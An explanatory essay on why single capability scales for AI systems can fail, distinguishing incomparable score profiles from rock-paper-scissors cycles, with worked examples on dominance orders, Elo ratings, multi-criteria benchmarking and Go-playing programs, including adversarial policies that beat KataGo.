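# Incomparability and Cyclic Dominance as Two Failures of an AI Capability Scale

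## What does a single scale of capability require?

A capability scale assigns each AI system a number, with higher numbers for more capable systems. Examples include average scores over a set of tests and leaderboard ratings based on head-to-head comparisons. The main assumption behind these scales is that AI systems can be put in a single order, as people can be by height.

The order can fail in two ways. Two systems may be better at different tasks, so that neither ranks above the other. Or systems may beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Both failures undermine a league table, and people often conflate them under a phrase like "capability is multidimensional", but the mathematics of orderings distinguishes them precisely. Economists developed much of this mathematics to study people's preferences among goods.

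### Two small cases

Suppose one system scores 90 on a coding test and 30 on a translation test, while another scores 30 on coding and 90 on translation. A system's list of scores is its capability profile. One profile dominates another if its scores are at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. Neither profile dominates here. The first system is better for someone who needs code, and the second for someone who needs translation, but the four scores don't determine which is more capable overall. Averaging the scores gives both systems 60, but this assumes that a point of coding is worth exactly as much as a point of translation.

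If three rock-paper-scissors players each always make the same move, Paper beats Rock, Scissors beats Paper, and Rock beats Scissors. Here "beats" means "wins more often than not in direct comparison", and the comparison can be a match, a vote between two answers or a judge's choice. Every pair has a clear winner, so no information is missing, but the three results cannot be combined into a ranking because whichever player is ranked first has lost to one of the others.

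The two test-takers supply too few verdicts to make a ranking. The three players supply one too many.

### The terms

All the terms that follow are defined from one relation, "at least as capable as". System A ranks above system B if A is at least as capable as B but B is not at least as capable as A. The two systems are tied if each is at least as capable as the other, and incomparable if neither is. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2025) sets up the theory of preference in the same way, and the scheme applies to AI systems without change.

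A relation is complete if it ranks every pair as better, worse or equal. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as capable as B and B is at least as capable as C, A is also at least as capable as C. It follows that if A is more capable than B and B is more capable than C, then A is more capable than C. Rankings by height or by score on a single test are both complete and transitive.

A cycle is a chain of three or more wins that returns to its start, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A partial order is a transitive relation that has no cycles but may leave some pairs incomparable.

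Dominance among profiles is a partial order. If A scores at least as high as B on every task, and B at least as high as C, then A scores at least as high as C on every task. If either of those comparisons is strict on some task, A scores strictly higher than C on that task. Dominance therefore cannot form a cycle, because some system would have to score higher than itself on some task. Comparing test scores only by dominance can still leave any number of pairs incomparable. A cycle can arise only from another way of comparing systems, such as playing them against each other.

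### A number that reproduces the whole relation

A capability scale fully captures the comparisons between systems if it gives each system A a number f(A) such that f(A) is at least f(B) exactly when A is at least as capable as B. For a finite set of systems, such numbers exist if and only if the relation "at least as capable as" is complete and transitive.

Half of the proof is short. For any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive, so a relation that matches the numbers exactly must also have both properties.

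For the other half, each system's count is the number of systems in the set, including itself, that it is at least as capable as. If A is at least as capable as B, then by transitivity A is also at least as capable as every system in B's count, so A's count is at least as large as B's. If A is not at least as capable as B, then by completeness B is at least as capable as A, so B's count includes every system in A's. B's count also includes B itself, which A's does not, so B's count is strictly larger. A's count is therefore at least as large as B's exactly when A is at least as capable as B.

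If three systems score 90, 60 and 30 on a single test, the counts are 3, 2 and 1. The numbers 300, 20 and 7 would work equally well, because only the order of the numbers matters at this stage. The result therefore doesn't justify calling one system "twice as capable" as another.

Both small cases fail the test. The profiles 90/30 and 30/90 fail because the relation between them is not complete. Two numbers are either equal or unequal, and neither corresponds to "incomparable". Rock, Paper and Scissors fail because their relation is not transitive. With this result alone, the two failures would look alike.

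### A number that never contradicts the relation

A less demanding scale requires only that A get a higher number than B whenever A ranks above B. A higher number does not imply a higher rank, since the two systems may be incomparable. For a finite set of systems, such a scale exists if and only if the comparisons contain no cycle.

A cycle rules out a single scale. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, their scores would have to satisfy f(A) > f(B) > f(C) > f(A), which is impossible because no number is larger than itself.

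If there is no cycle, the numbers can be assigned from the bottom up. A walk that starts at any system and keeps stepping to one ranked below it never revisits a system. Because the set is finite, the walk must end at a system with nothing below it. That system gets the number 1 and is removed. Among the remaining systems there is again one with nothing below it, which gets the number 2, and the same step is repeated until every system has a number. If A ranks above B, A cannot be at the bottom while B is still in the set, so B is removed first and gets the smaller number.

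Economists call this a Richter–Peleg representation, after Marcel Richter and Bezalel Peleg, and their usual definition adds a clause: tied systems must get equal numbers. With that clause a cycle that runs through ties does as much damage as any other. If A ties with B, B ties with C, and C ranks above A, then the ties force all three numbers to be equal while the last comparison forbids it. Gorno and Monteiro prove that the absence of every such cycle is necessary and sufficient on any finite or countable set. (The construction above needs only one extra step, which is to merge tied systems into groups before numbering them.)

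On an uncountably infinite set, even a complete and transitive relation may be impossible to represent on a numerical scale. One example is the set of points in a square in dictionary order, which compares first coordinates and uses second coordinates only to break ties. An evaluator who ranks systems by one test and breaks ties with another uses the same kind of order, but a finite list of systems can always be numbered to match its ranking.

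This weaker kind of number is possible with incomparable pairs but not with cyclic dominance. Incomparable pairs leave a scale incomplete, but there is always at least one way to assign numbers that agree with every existing comparison, and usually many. With a cycle, any scale must reverse at least one direct comparison or turn it into a tie.

| | Example | Number that reproduces the relation | Number that never contradicts it |
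|---|---|---|---|
| Neither failure | Three systems that score 90, 60 and 30 on one test | Yes | Yes |
| Incomparability only | The profiles 90/30 and 30/90, compared by dominance | No | Yes |
| Cycle only | Rock, Paper and Scissors | No | No |
| Both failures | Rock, Paper and Scissors, plus a translation program that plays no games | No | No |

The bottom row follows a construction by Gorno and Monteiro, who add to a three-member cycle one item that cannot be compared with the other three. The translation program does not cause the cycle, which would remain without it. An AI evaluation that shows both failures may therefore have two separate problems.

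It is easy to assign numbers to score profiles without contradicting dominance. *Extending Utility Representations of Partial Orders* gives the general rule that any function that strictly increases with the scores, such as their sum, respects dominance. A benchmark average therefore never places a dominated system above the one that dominates it, as long as every task has positive weight. The average also ranks all the incomparable pairs, but their order depends on the weights.

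### A tie is not incomparability

Incomparable systems cannot always be given the same number, as if they were tied. Suppose a third system scores 50 on both coding and translation, and a fourth scores 40 on both. The 50/50 system dominates the 40/40 system. The 90/30 system is incomparable with both, since it is far ahead of each on coding and behind each on translation. If incomparable systems shared a number, all three would have the same one, even though the 50/50 system is better than the 40/40 system.

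Incomparable systems are not tied. If they were, 90/30 would equal both 50/50 and 40/40, so 50/50 would equal 40/40, but 50/50 ranks above 40/40. When the relation is transitive, any system that ranks above one of two tied systems also ranks above the other. This does not hold for incomparable systems. Neither 40/40 nor 90/30 is better than the other, yet 50/50 ranks above 40/40 and not above 90/30.

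A slight improvement to one system also distinguishes a tie from incomparability. If two systems tie, any improvement to one puts it ahead. But a system that improves from 90/30 to 91/31 is still incomparable with one at 50/50.

A weighted average ranks all three systems, but the position of the 90/30 system depends entirely on the weights. With equal weights it gets 60, ahead of the other two, which get 50 and 40. With a quarter of the weight on coding it gets 45, between the two, and with a tenth it gets 36, below both. The 50/50 system stays above the 40/40 system in all three orders, as it must, because it scores higher on both measures. These are three of the orders that fill in the gaps of the same partial order.

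A reader who has only the numbers cannot tell which systems were comparable. Gorno and Monteiro point out that two items with the same number may be tied or incomparable. Two systems with different numbers may be truly ranked, or they may be incomparable systems that somebody chose to rank. The system with the highest number in a set is still always undominated, meaning that no other system in the set dominates it, because a system that did would have a higher number.

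The guarantee does not hold in reverse. Three systems, 50/50, 90/30 and 40/40, are enough to rule out a number whose top scorers on every shortlist are exactly the undominated systems. On the shortlist of 50/50 and 90/30, both systems are undominated, so they would need equal numbers. The same is true of 90/30 and 40/40. That again makes 50/50 equal to 40/40, even though 50/50 dominates 40/40. Gorno and Monteiro give this argument for three abstract items arranged in the same pattern.

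Measurement error makes the definition of "level" matter in practice. Suppose three systems score 70, 68 and 66 on one test, and the evaluator ignores differences of less than three points. The first system is then level with the second, and the second with the third, but the first is above the third. If "level" means tied, the three systems form a cycle that includes ties, so no numerical scale can give tied systems equal values and still place the first above the third. If "level" means only that the test does not separate two systems, the result is a partial order, and the raw scores are a scale consistent with this order. The second reading seems better to me for test scores with error bars, since failing to detect a difference is poor evidence of equality.

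### Not transitive is not the same as cyclic

A relation can be non-transitive without containing a rock-paper-scissors cycle, though people often use the two terms as synonyms. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, but nobody has compared A with C. Transitivity requires A to rank above C, and the record contains no such result, so the recorded relation is not transitive, but it has no cycle. Scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C agree with every recorded result. Gorno and Monteiro use this pattern to show that scores can avoid contradicting a relation even when the relation is not transitive.

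In a record of matches, an untested pair looks the same as a pair that was tested and found incomparable. More tests can fill in the missing result between A and C, but more testing on the same two tasks will not make 90/30 dominate 30/90. A scale fitted to an incomplete record is provisional, even when it fits that record perfectly, because the missing results could contradict it. If A beats C, the three systems form a ranking, but if C beats A, they form a cycle and the numbers 2, 1 and 0 are wrong.

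If every pair of systems has a winner, any failure of transitivity produces a cycle. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C. Then C must beat A, because one of them has to win, which completes the cycle.

If every pair of systems has met and every match has a winner, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D do. In a longer cycle, the same step either finds a cycle of three or leaves a cycle with one fewer member, so repeating it eventually produces a cycle of three. A full round robin can therefore be checked for cycles by checking every group of three, which for ten systems means 120 groups. This check can miss cycles when some matches are missing. If A never met C and B never met D, the four-member cycle above contains no cycle of three.

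### Elo ratings

The best-known way to turn pairwise results into a scale comes from chess. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, devised a system that gives each player one number, fitted so that rating differences predict the chance of winning. If A has rating a and B has rating b, the expected score of A against B is

1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 100 points to every rating changes no prediction, and a rating has meaning only within the pool of players that produced it.

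If three players are rated 1600, 1400 and 1200, the 1600 player's 200-point lead over the 1400 player gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. The 1400 player has the same expected score against the 1200 player. The 1600 player leads the 1200 player by 400 points, which gives an expected score of 10/11, or about 0.91. After each game, the system changes a player's rating in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. With a common step size of 32, the 1600 player gains about 8 points for beating the 1400 player and drops about 24 for losing.

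Elo ratings thus require the sizes of the players' advantages to be consistent with one another, as well as the order of the players. If the top player scored only 0.60 against the bottom player, with the other two results unchanged, there would be no cycle, and the order of the three ratings would still agree with who beats whom. But no three ratings would reproduce all three scores. Data can therefore depart from the Elo formula without containing a cycle. A rating method can add further errors when matches are few or unevenly spread.

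The formula still returns ratings when there is a real cycle. Suppose Rock, Paper and Scissors each score 0.76 against the player they beat and 0.24 against the player they lose to, and every pair meets equally often. All three have the same total score, so their best-fitting ratings are equal, say 1500 each, and the predicted score in every match is 0.5. Three players who drew every game would get the same ratings.

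## What can be said when systems are better at different tasks?

Dominance cannot rank the profiles 90/30 and 30/90 against each other, but in a larger set it usually ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. How often real models are incomparable is an empirical question for later. The table below gives invented scores for five systems that took the same two tests.

| System | Coding | Translation | Dominates |
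|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 80 | 60 | Cedar, Elm |
| Beech | 50 | 90 | Elm |
| Cedar | 70 | 50 | Elm |
| Elm | 40 | 40 | None |
| Fir | 95 | 20 | None |

The testing conditions also have to match. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which proposes a way of profiling language models, notes that a ranking or a set of undominated models is meaningful only within one evaluation context. If Ash took a coding test with a search tool and Cedar took it without one, their scores would be a weak basis for comparing them.

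### The dominance order

In a diagram of this order, lines run down from each system to those it dominates. One line runs from Ash through Cedar to Elm, and another runs from Beech to Elm. Fir has no lines because it has the best coding score and the worst translation score. Dominance ranks four of the ten pairs and leaves the other six unranked.

Because dominance is transitive, Ash dominates Elm as well as Cedar. A finite set always has at least one undominated system. An upward walk starts at any system and repeatedly moves to one that dominates the current system. Like the downward walk in the previous section, it must end, and it can end only at an undominated system. From Elm, the walk can go to Cedar and then Ash, or straight to Beech. The undominated systems here are Ash, Beech and Fir.

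The same walk shows that every dominated system has an undominated one above it. Someone who wants a single system and cares only about these two tests can therefore drop Cedar and Elm without deciding how much coding matters.

That shortlist depends on which systems and tasks are in the table. If Ash were withdrawn, Cedar would become undominated even though its own scores had not changed. Adding a task can end one system's dominance over another, but it can create dominance only between systems that had identical scores on every earlier task. If Elm came first on a new chess test, for example, no system would still dominate it. With enough tasks, every system can end up undominated and therefore on the shortlist.

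### Completing the order

In 1930 Edward Szpilrajn proved that every partial order can be extended to a full ranking, called a completion, that keeps all its existing comparisons. For a finite set, the bottom-up numbering described earlier produces one. Szpilrajn also showed that a completion can rank either member of an incomparable pair higher.

Take Ash and Beech. Placing Beech above Ash also forces Beech above Cedar, because Ash is above Cedar. Placing Ash above Beech forces nothing new, since the only system below Beech is Elm, and Ash already dominates Elm. Neither choice can create a cycle, because a cycle would require the opposite ranking of Ash and Beech to be in place already. Repeating the step on the remaining open pairs eventually gives a full ranking. (For infinite sets the proof needs a form of the axiom of choice.)

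A claim that one system is above another therefore holds in every completion exactly when the partial order already contains it. Ash is above Cedar in every completion, but it is above Beech in some and below it in others.

The number of completions measures how much of the ranking the scores leave undecided. Ash, Cedar and Elm must appear in that order. Beech can go in any of the three places above Elm, and Fir can then go in any of five places, so there are 3 × 5 = 15 completions. For five systems, the number can range from one, when they form a single chain, to 120, when none dominates another.

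Each system also has a range of possible ranks. Its best rank is one more than the number of systems that dominate it, and its worst is the total number of systems minus the number it dominates. Ash can rank from first to third, and Elm can rank only fourth or fifth. Fir can rank from first to last, so any exact rank for Fir depends on a choice about the tasks.

The share of completions that place Ash above Beech is not the probability that Ash is more capable. Ash is above Beech in 10 of the 15 completions, but if Cedar is removed from the table, Ash is above Beech in exactly half of the completions. Including Cedar adds no information about how well the other two systems translate or code, so the rise from a half to two-thirds comes only from the counting.

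### What weights can change

Since an average with positive weights always respects dominance, changing the weights can reorder only incomparable pairs.

Let w be the weight on coding and 1 − w the weight on translation. Ash then scores 60 + 20w and Beech scores 90 − 40w, so Beech leads when w is below one half and Ash leads when w is above it. With two tasks, each incomparable pair swaps places exactly once as the weight moves from translation to coding. The six incomparable pairs swap at six different weights, which gives seven rankings.

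Those seven are fewer than half of the 15 completions. For example, no weighted average produces the order Ash, Cedar, Beech, Elm, Fir, because Fir comes last only if coding has little weight, and then Beech comes first.

| System | Possible ranks in all completions | Possible ranks under weighted averages |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1–3 | 1–2 |
| Beech | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| Cedar | 2–4 | 3–4 |
| Elm | 4–5 | 4–5 |
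| Fir | 1–5 | 1–5 |

Other scoring rules can produce the missing eight orders. One such rule numbers the systems from 5 for the first in the desired order down to 1 for the last. A profile's score is the highest number among the systems that the profile equals or exceeds on both tests, plus a thousandth of the profile's total points. This rule is contrived, but the score rises whenever any task result improves, and the rule gives the desired order. So an evaluator who reports that a ranking is stable "under all weights" has checked only one family of scoring rules.

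A system can be undominated without coming first under any weighted average, and this matters most for all-rounders. Suppose three systems score 90/30, 30/90 and 50/50 on two tasks. None dominates another, so the 50/50 system is undominated. If the first task has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the two specialists average 30 + 60w and 90 − 60w. These averages add up to 120, so at least one specialist averages 60 or more at every weight, while the all-rounder averages 50.

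The all-rounder can still outscore either specialist, but not both at the same weighting. It beats the 90/30 system when coding has less than a third of the weight, and the 30/90 system when coding has more than two-thirds.

The result makes sense for a user who sends each job to one of the two specialists at random, because that user averages 60 on both kinds of work, more than the all-rounder's 50. But a user who must pick one system and needs adequate results on both tasks may reasonably prefer the all-rounder. The harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores, gives each specialist 45 and the all-rounder 50. The geometric mean penalizes them less and still puts the specialists ahead, at about 52. Whether the all-rounder ranks first therefore depends on the form of the score as well as on the weights.

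People may also agree on a range of weights without agreeing on a single one. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) allows for this by including the set of weights that users may request in its definition of a benchmark. If everyone accepts a coding weight between 0.4 and 0.6, the five systems fall into three groups: Ash and Beech, then Cedar and Fir, then Elm. Only the order within each pair stays open, which reduces the number of completions from 15 to 4. This doesn't settle whether one set of weights is correct.

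### Several numbers instead of one

A single number cannot represent a partial order in which some systems are incomparable, but several numbers can. The two test scores reproduce the dominance order of the five systems exactly, because one system ranks above another when neither of its scores is lower and at least one is higher. Economists call this a multi-utility representation. Each system gets several numbers, and A is at least as capable as B exactly when each of A's numbers is at least as high as B's corresponding number.

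The agreed range of weights can also be represented this way, using each system's average at the two ends of the range, 0.4 and 0.6. Ash gets 68 and 72, Beech gets 74 and 66, and Cedar gets 58 and 62. Ash is ahead of Cedar on both numbers, while Ash and Beech each lead on one. These two averages are enough because each system's average changes linearly with the weight, so a system that leads another at both ends also leads it everywhere between them.

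The order dimension of a partial order is the smallest number of full rankings that reproduce it, with A above B exactly when A is above B in every ranking. The order on the five systems has dimension 2. Ordering systems by d tests gives a dimension of at most d, and often less, because some tests may add no new disagreement.

Three tests cannot always be reduced to two rankings. Suppose three strong systems each have one weak spot, with test scores of 40/90/90, 90/40/90 and 90/90/40. Three weak systems each have one relative strength, with scores of 50/30/30, 30/50/30 and 30/30/50. Each weak system is incomparable with the strong system whose weak spot matches its strength, and the other two strong systems dominate it. To show that a matching pair is incomparable, at least one ranking must place the weak system above the strong one.

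No ranking can place the weak system above the strong one in two matching pairs at once. Call the pairs weak 1 and strong 1, and weak 2 and strong 2. Strong 1 dominates weak 2, and strong 2 dominates weak 1. A ranking with weak 1 above strong 1 and weak 2 above strong 2 would therefore have to run from weak 1 to strong 1, weak 2, strong 2 and back to weak 1, which is impossible. Each matching pair needs its own ranking, so three pairs need three, and any report that gives each of these six systems only two numbers will either miss a case of dominance or show one that doesn't exist.

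### Missing scores and small differences

Some gaps come from missing tests rather than from the systems. If Beech had no translation score, its coding score of 50 would still be too low for it to dominate Ash, Cedar or Fir. But whether Ash dominates Beech would be unknown until Beech took a translation test, because the answer depends on whether Beech scores more than 60.

*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) handles missing results by considering every possible completion of a task's ranking. Suppose a task ranks system 1 above system 2, and system 3 did not take the test. System 3 could go above both, between them or below both. It is above system 1 in one of these three completions and above system 2 in two, so the method credits it with a third of a win over system 1 and two-thirds of a win over system 2. The method then adds these credits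 over all tasks and ranks the systems by their totals.

In the basic version, a system that has no score on a task gets credit for beating half of its rivals on that task. That is a neutral guess if scores are missing by chance. Himmi and colleagues list high running costs and private systems among the reasons scores are missing, and neither is obviously random. A developer who expects a result in the bottom half would also benefit from withholding it. The filled-in ranking is useful as an estimate, but readers should be able to see which comparisons came from tests.

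Measurement error can also make two systems incomparable. A system that scores 80 on one task and 60 on translation is formally incomparable with one that scores 70 and 61, but only because of one translation point. If scores vary by three points when the tests are repeated, a one-point difference is weak evidence of a real trade-off.

Dominance becomes harder to detect as the number of tasks grows. Suppose one system is truly better on each of 20 tasks, and each test independently has a 95% chance of showing it. The chance that all 20 tests do so is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the published scores would fail to show dominance nearly two times in three.

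*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2022) describes two simple rules for comparing systems on several measures. Under the strict rule, one system counts as better only if it is significantly better on every measure. Under the looser rule, it needs a significant lead on at least one measure and no significant deficit on any other. Suppose one system scores 80 and 60 on two measures, another scores 70 and 61, and the error is three points. Only the looser rule ranks them, and it puts the first system ahead.

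The looser rule produces false winners more often than its stated error rate allows, and the strict one misses many real differences. Jansen and colleagues compared both rules with their own test on seven simulated classifiers (programs that sort data into categories), among which they had built in ten true cases of dominance. Their test recovered the true order at least as well as the strict rule in all 12 combinations of sample size and performance gap.

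### Generalised stochastic dominance

The method behind that test, generalised stochastic dominance, compares systems over many data sets and several quality measures without choosing weights between the measures. It considers all the utility functions, or overall scores, that fit the available information. Each function must rise when a result improves on every measure. Where the size of a difference is meaningful, as with accuracy, the function must also rise more for larger improvements. One system dominates another if its average utility over the data sets is at least as high under every such function. This is a multi-utility representation with a very large set of functions. A computer can check for dominance by searching for the function least favourable to the claim.

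*Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two classifiers compared on accuracy and speed across four data sets. The first has accuracies of 0.75 (slow), 0.85 (fast), 0.91 (fast) and 0.96 (slow). The second has 0.99 (slow), 0.91 (fast), 0.85 (fast) and 0.75 (slow). Each is better on some data sets, so neither dominates data set by data set. But if all four data sets are equally likely, their order doesn't matter, and the lists differ only in that the second has 0.99 where the first has 0.96. The second classifier therefore dominates under generalised stochastic dominance.

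The method can rank more pairs of systems because it treats data sets as interchangeable draws from a population. If coding and translation were two equally likely data sets with one accuracy measure, systems scoring 90/30 and 30/90 would tie, because each has one 90 and one 30. If coding and translation were two separate measures, the systems would remain incomparable. The method does not assign weights to measures, but the choice of data sets still acts as a weighting.

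In their main experiment, Jansen and colleagues compared seven standard classifiers on 80 data sets from OpenML, a public platform for machine-learning results. They measured accuracy, training time and prediction time. The decision tree dominated gradient boosting, a support vector machine, logistic regression and a regularised linear model. The other 17 of the 21 pairs of classifiers were incomparable.

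The undominated set contained the decision tree, random forest and k-nearest neighbours. The older rule, which removes a classifier only if a single rival beats it on every data set, kept all seven. The new rule still left 1,008 of the 5,040 possible rankings open. The decision tree could rank anywhere from first to third, and random forest from first to seventh. The simple decision tree ranked high partly because the comparison counted computing time, and a comparison on accuracy alone could look quite different.

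These results describe only the sample, so the researchers also tested whether the support vector machine was undominated in the wider population of data sets. They found significant evidence that k-nearest neighbours, gradient boosting, random forest and the regularised linear model did not dominate it. This finding would hold even if up to 7 of the 80 data sets had come from an unrelated source. The evidence against dominance by the decision tree or logistic regression did not reach the same threshold.

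*Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2024) compared 354 combinations of language model and decoding method, the rule by which a model turns its word probabilities into text. The combinations were tested on coherence, diversity and perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is. One combination clearly dominated the other in only a very small share of the pairwise comparisons.

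The researchers then took the four combinations rated highest by a model similar to Elo, all of which used the same Mistral model. Each of 1,314 prompts gave a partial order of the four, and the researchers found the most typical order by measuring how central each order was among those observed. According to the survey *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (2024), this measure treats each partial order as a whole instead of splitting it into pairs. The most typical order, with a centrality of 0.977, ranked none of the four above another, although the rating model had ranked them from first to fourth. However, the study does not distinguish ties from incomparability, so some of the unranked pairs may reflect near-equal results rather than trade-offs.

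Few evaluations report their results this way. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of text-generation papers with a true multi-criteria comparison fell from 10.2% in 2022 to 7.6% in 2024. A majority vote among measures, one of the usual alternatives, can create cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of one language-model benchmark.

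The 2025 study also applied generalised stochastic dominance to human writing and five decoding rules, using 50 prompts, one automatic score and ratings from two of the researchers. Human writing was undominated at the 5% significance level, which is evidence that no decoding rule was at least as good under every admissible score. This result does not show that human writing was best. The result would lose significance if more than one of the 50 prompts came from a different source.

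## What is a rock-paper-scissors cycle among AI systems?

Scores on separate tests can leave two systems unranked. A match between them usually produces a winner, so a full round robin can rank every pair. But the results may form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Most of the evidence on such cycles comes from games, where the rules determine the winner. Votes on written answers can also form cycles, although the judge may cause them.

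### Why Elo rates rock, paper and scissors equally

No scale can fit every result in a cycle, and for Elo ratings the size of the mismatch can be measured using odds. A player's odds are its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. If A and B have ratings a and b, the Elo formula gives odds of 10^((a − b)/400) that A beats B. When the Elo odds that A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A are multiplied together, the rating differences cancel, so the product is 1 whatever the ratings are.

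In a cycle, all three odds are above 1, so their product is too. If Rock, Paper and Scissors each win 76% of their games against the player they beat, each pair has odds of about 3.2 and the product is about 32. The same argument works for a cycle of any length.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo ratings stop changing when each player's predicted total score equals its actual total. Rock, Paper and Scissors each score 1 in total, from one win and one loss, so they end up with the same rating.

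Because only totals matter, the choice of opponents can decide who comes first. Suppose someone enters a second copy of Scissors, and the two copies score 0.5 against each other. Rock's total rises to 1.76, each Scissors has 1.5, and Paper has 1.24. Rock is now first and Paper last, although Paper still beats Rock 76% of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that entering many copies of one system inflates the rating of any system that beats it. If the results fitted the Elo formula exactly, extra entrants would not change the order of the existing players.

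### AlphaGo and Zen

A real case involves AlphaGo, the Go program DeepMind used to defeat leading professionals. AlphaGo used a policy network, which suggests moves, and a value network, which estimates who is winning. Its developers also tested versions without some of its parts. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to the published results of seven AlphaGo versions and Zen, a rival program. Three of these eight programs formed a cycle.

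| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first player | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value-network version against policy-network version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy-network version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value-network version | 60% | 42% |

Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. They ranked the policy-network version first, the value-network version second and Zen third, probably because the players' total scores against each other follow the same order. Out of a possible 2, the policy-network version scored 1.3, the value-network version 1.1 and Zen 0.6. The policy-network version lost 70% of its games against the value-network version but made up for this by winning every game against Zen. An extended form of Elo, with two more numbers per player, gave the right favourite in all three pairings.

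Zen's 60% win rate is the weakest evidence for this cycle, and its strength depends on how many games were played. A program evenly matched with its opponent would win at least 12 games out of 20 about a quarter of the time, but at least 60 out of 100 only about 3% of the time.

### "Best" and "better than the last one"

If the best system is the one that beats all the others, none of these three programs is the best, because each loses to one of the other two.

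A larger set that contains a cycle can still have a best member. If a fourth program beat all three in the cycle, it would be best, and the cycle would affect only the ranking below it. But if every pair has a winner and no system beats all the others, there must be a cycle. Each system then loses to at least one other, so if we start at any system and keep moving to one that beats it, we must eventually return to a system we have already visited.

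A series of product releases can follow the same cycle. Suppose a developer replaces a program whenever another one beats it. The developer starts with Zen, switches to the policy-network version, then to the value-network version, and then back to Zen, even though each program beat the one it replaced.

Adding up the rating gains would hide the loop. With Rock, Paper and Scissors, each replacement wins 76% of its games against the program it replaces, which corresponds to a lead of about 200 Elo points. After three replacements, the developer would be back at the original program but could claim that it had gained 600 points. Testing each new version against all the earlier ones would reveal the loop.

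### The player that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

The AlphaGo cycle arose among programs built to play well, but researchers can also create a cycle on purpose. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking programs trained against fixed copies of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to the network's weights.

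The researchers' first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, or looking ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. They then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

A second attacker, trained against the protected version, found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The researchers call this attacker "cyclic" because of the ring, not a cycle of wins.

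| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Protected | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unprotected | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unprotected | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

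The attacker, KataGo and human amateurs form a cycle, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. The attacker also won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

The researchers were looking for this pattern, because they wanted an attacker that exploited a specific weakness and would have hesitated to count a generally stronger Go player as an attack. Their result therefore shows that a deliberate search can find a cycle involving a superhuman program, but it provides little evidence of how often cycles arise among programs trained to play well.

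The cycle also depends on what the human knows, because someone who can beat both the attacker and KataGo is not part of it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attacker's strategy from its game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the trick was under way. The original attacker won none of its 50 games against a version released in May 2023, even though that version searched only 32 positions per move. After further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same version searching 4,096 positions per move, and 17.5% of 40 games when it searched 100,000. The attacker wins less than half its games at 4,096 positions, so the cycle is broken at that setting, but KataGo still has a serious weakness.

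Later attackers again won more than half their games against KataGo. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports a 65% win rate against a December 2023 version that searched 4,096 positions. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from that attack to the training data. Another new attacker still won 56% of its games against a May 2024 version that searched 65,536 positions. These win rates show only that the new attackers beat KataGo. A cycle also requires a player that beats one of these attackers and loses to KataGo.

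### Cycles between weak and strong play

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that cycles are most common among players of middling strength. It represents a game as a spinning top, where height is overall strength and width is the amount of cyclic dominance at that level. The top is narrow at both ends because few ways of playing beat or lose to nearly all others. It is wider in the middle, where many styles counter one another.

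One proof that very long cycles exist uses the fact that, in many games, players can exchange a lot of information through their early moves while either side can still win. A designer could therefore write strategies that each signal an identity number in the opening, look up the opponent's number in a shared table, and win or lose on purpose, as the table directs.

The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single large cycle. In tic-tac-toe, such a cycle can contain 47 strategies. In Go, where each player can signal by placing stones on one half of the board, the proof gives a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Nobody who wanted to win would play this way, so the proof does not show that trained systems form such cycles.

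The researchers also looked for the spinning-top shape in nine real games. For games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, they created about 1,000 computer players per game by varying the amount of search and the random seed, and included some that tried to lose. They then found a mixture of players that no single player could beat on average, and made its members the first group. They removed that group and repeated the step until no players were left.

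Rock, Paper and Scissors would form one group of three, while in a strict ranking each group would have only one member. In the real games, the largest groups were in the middle of the strength range and groups became smaller towards both ends, though some near the top still had more than one member.

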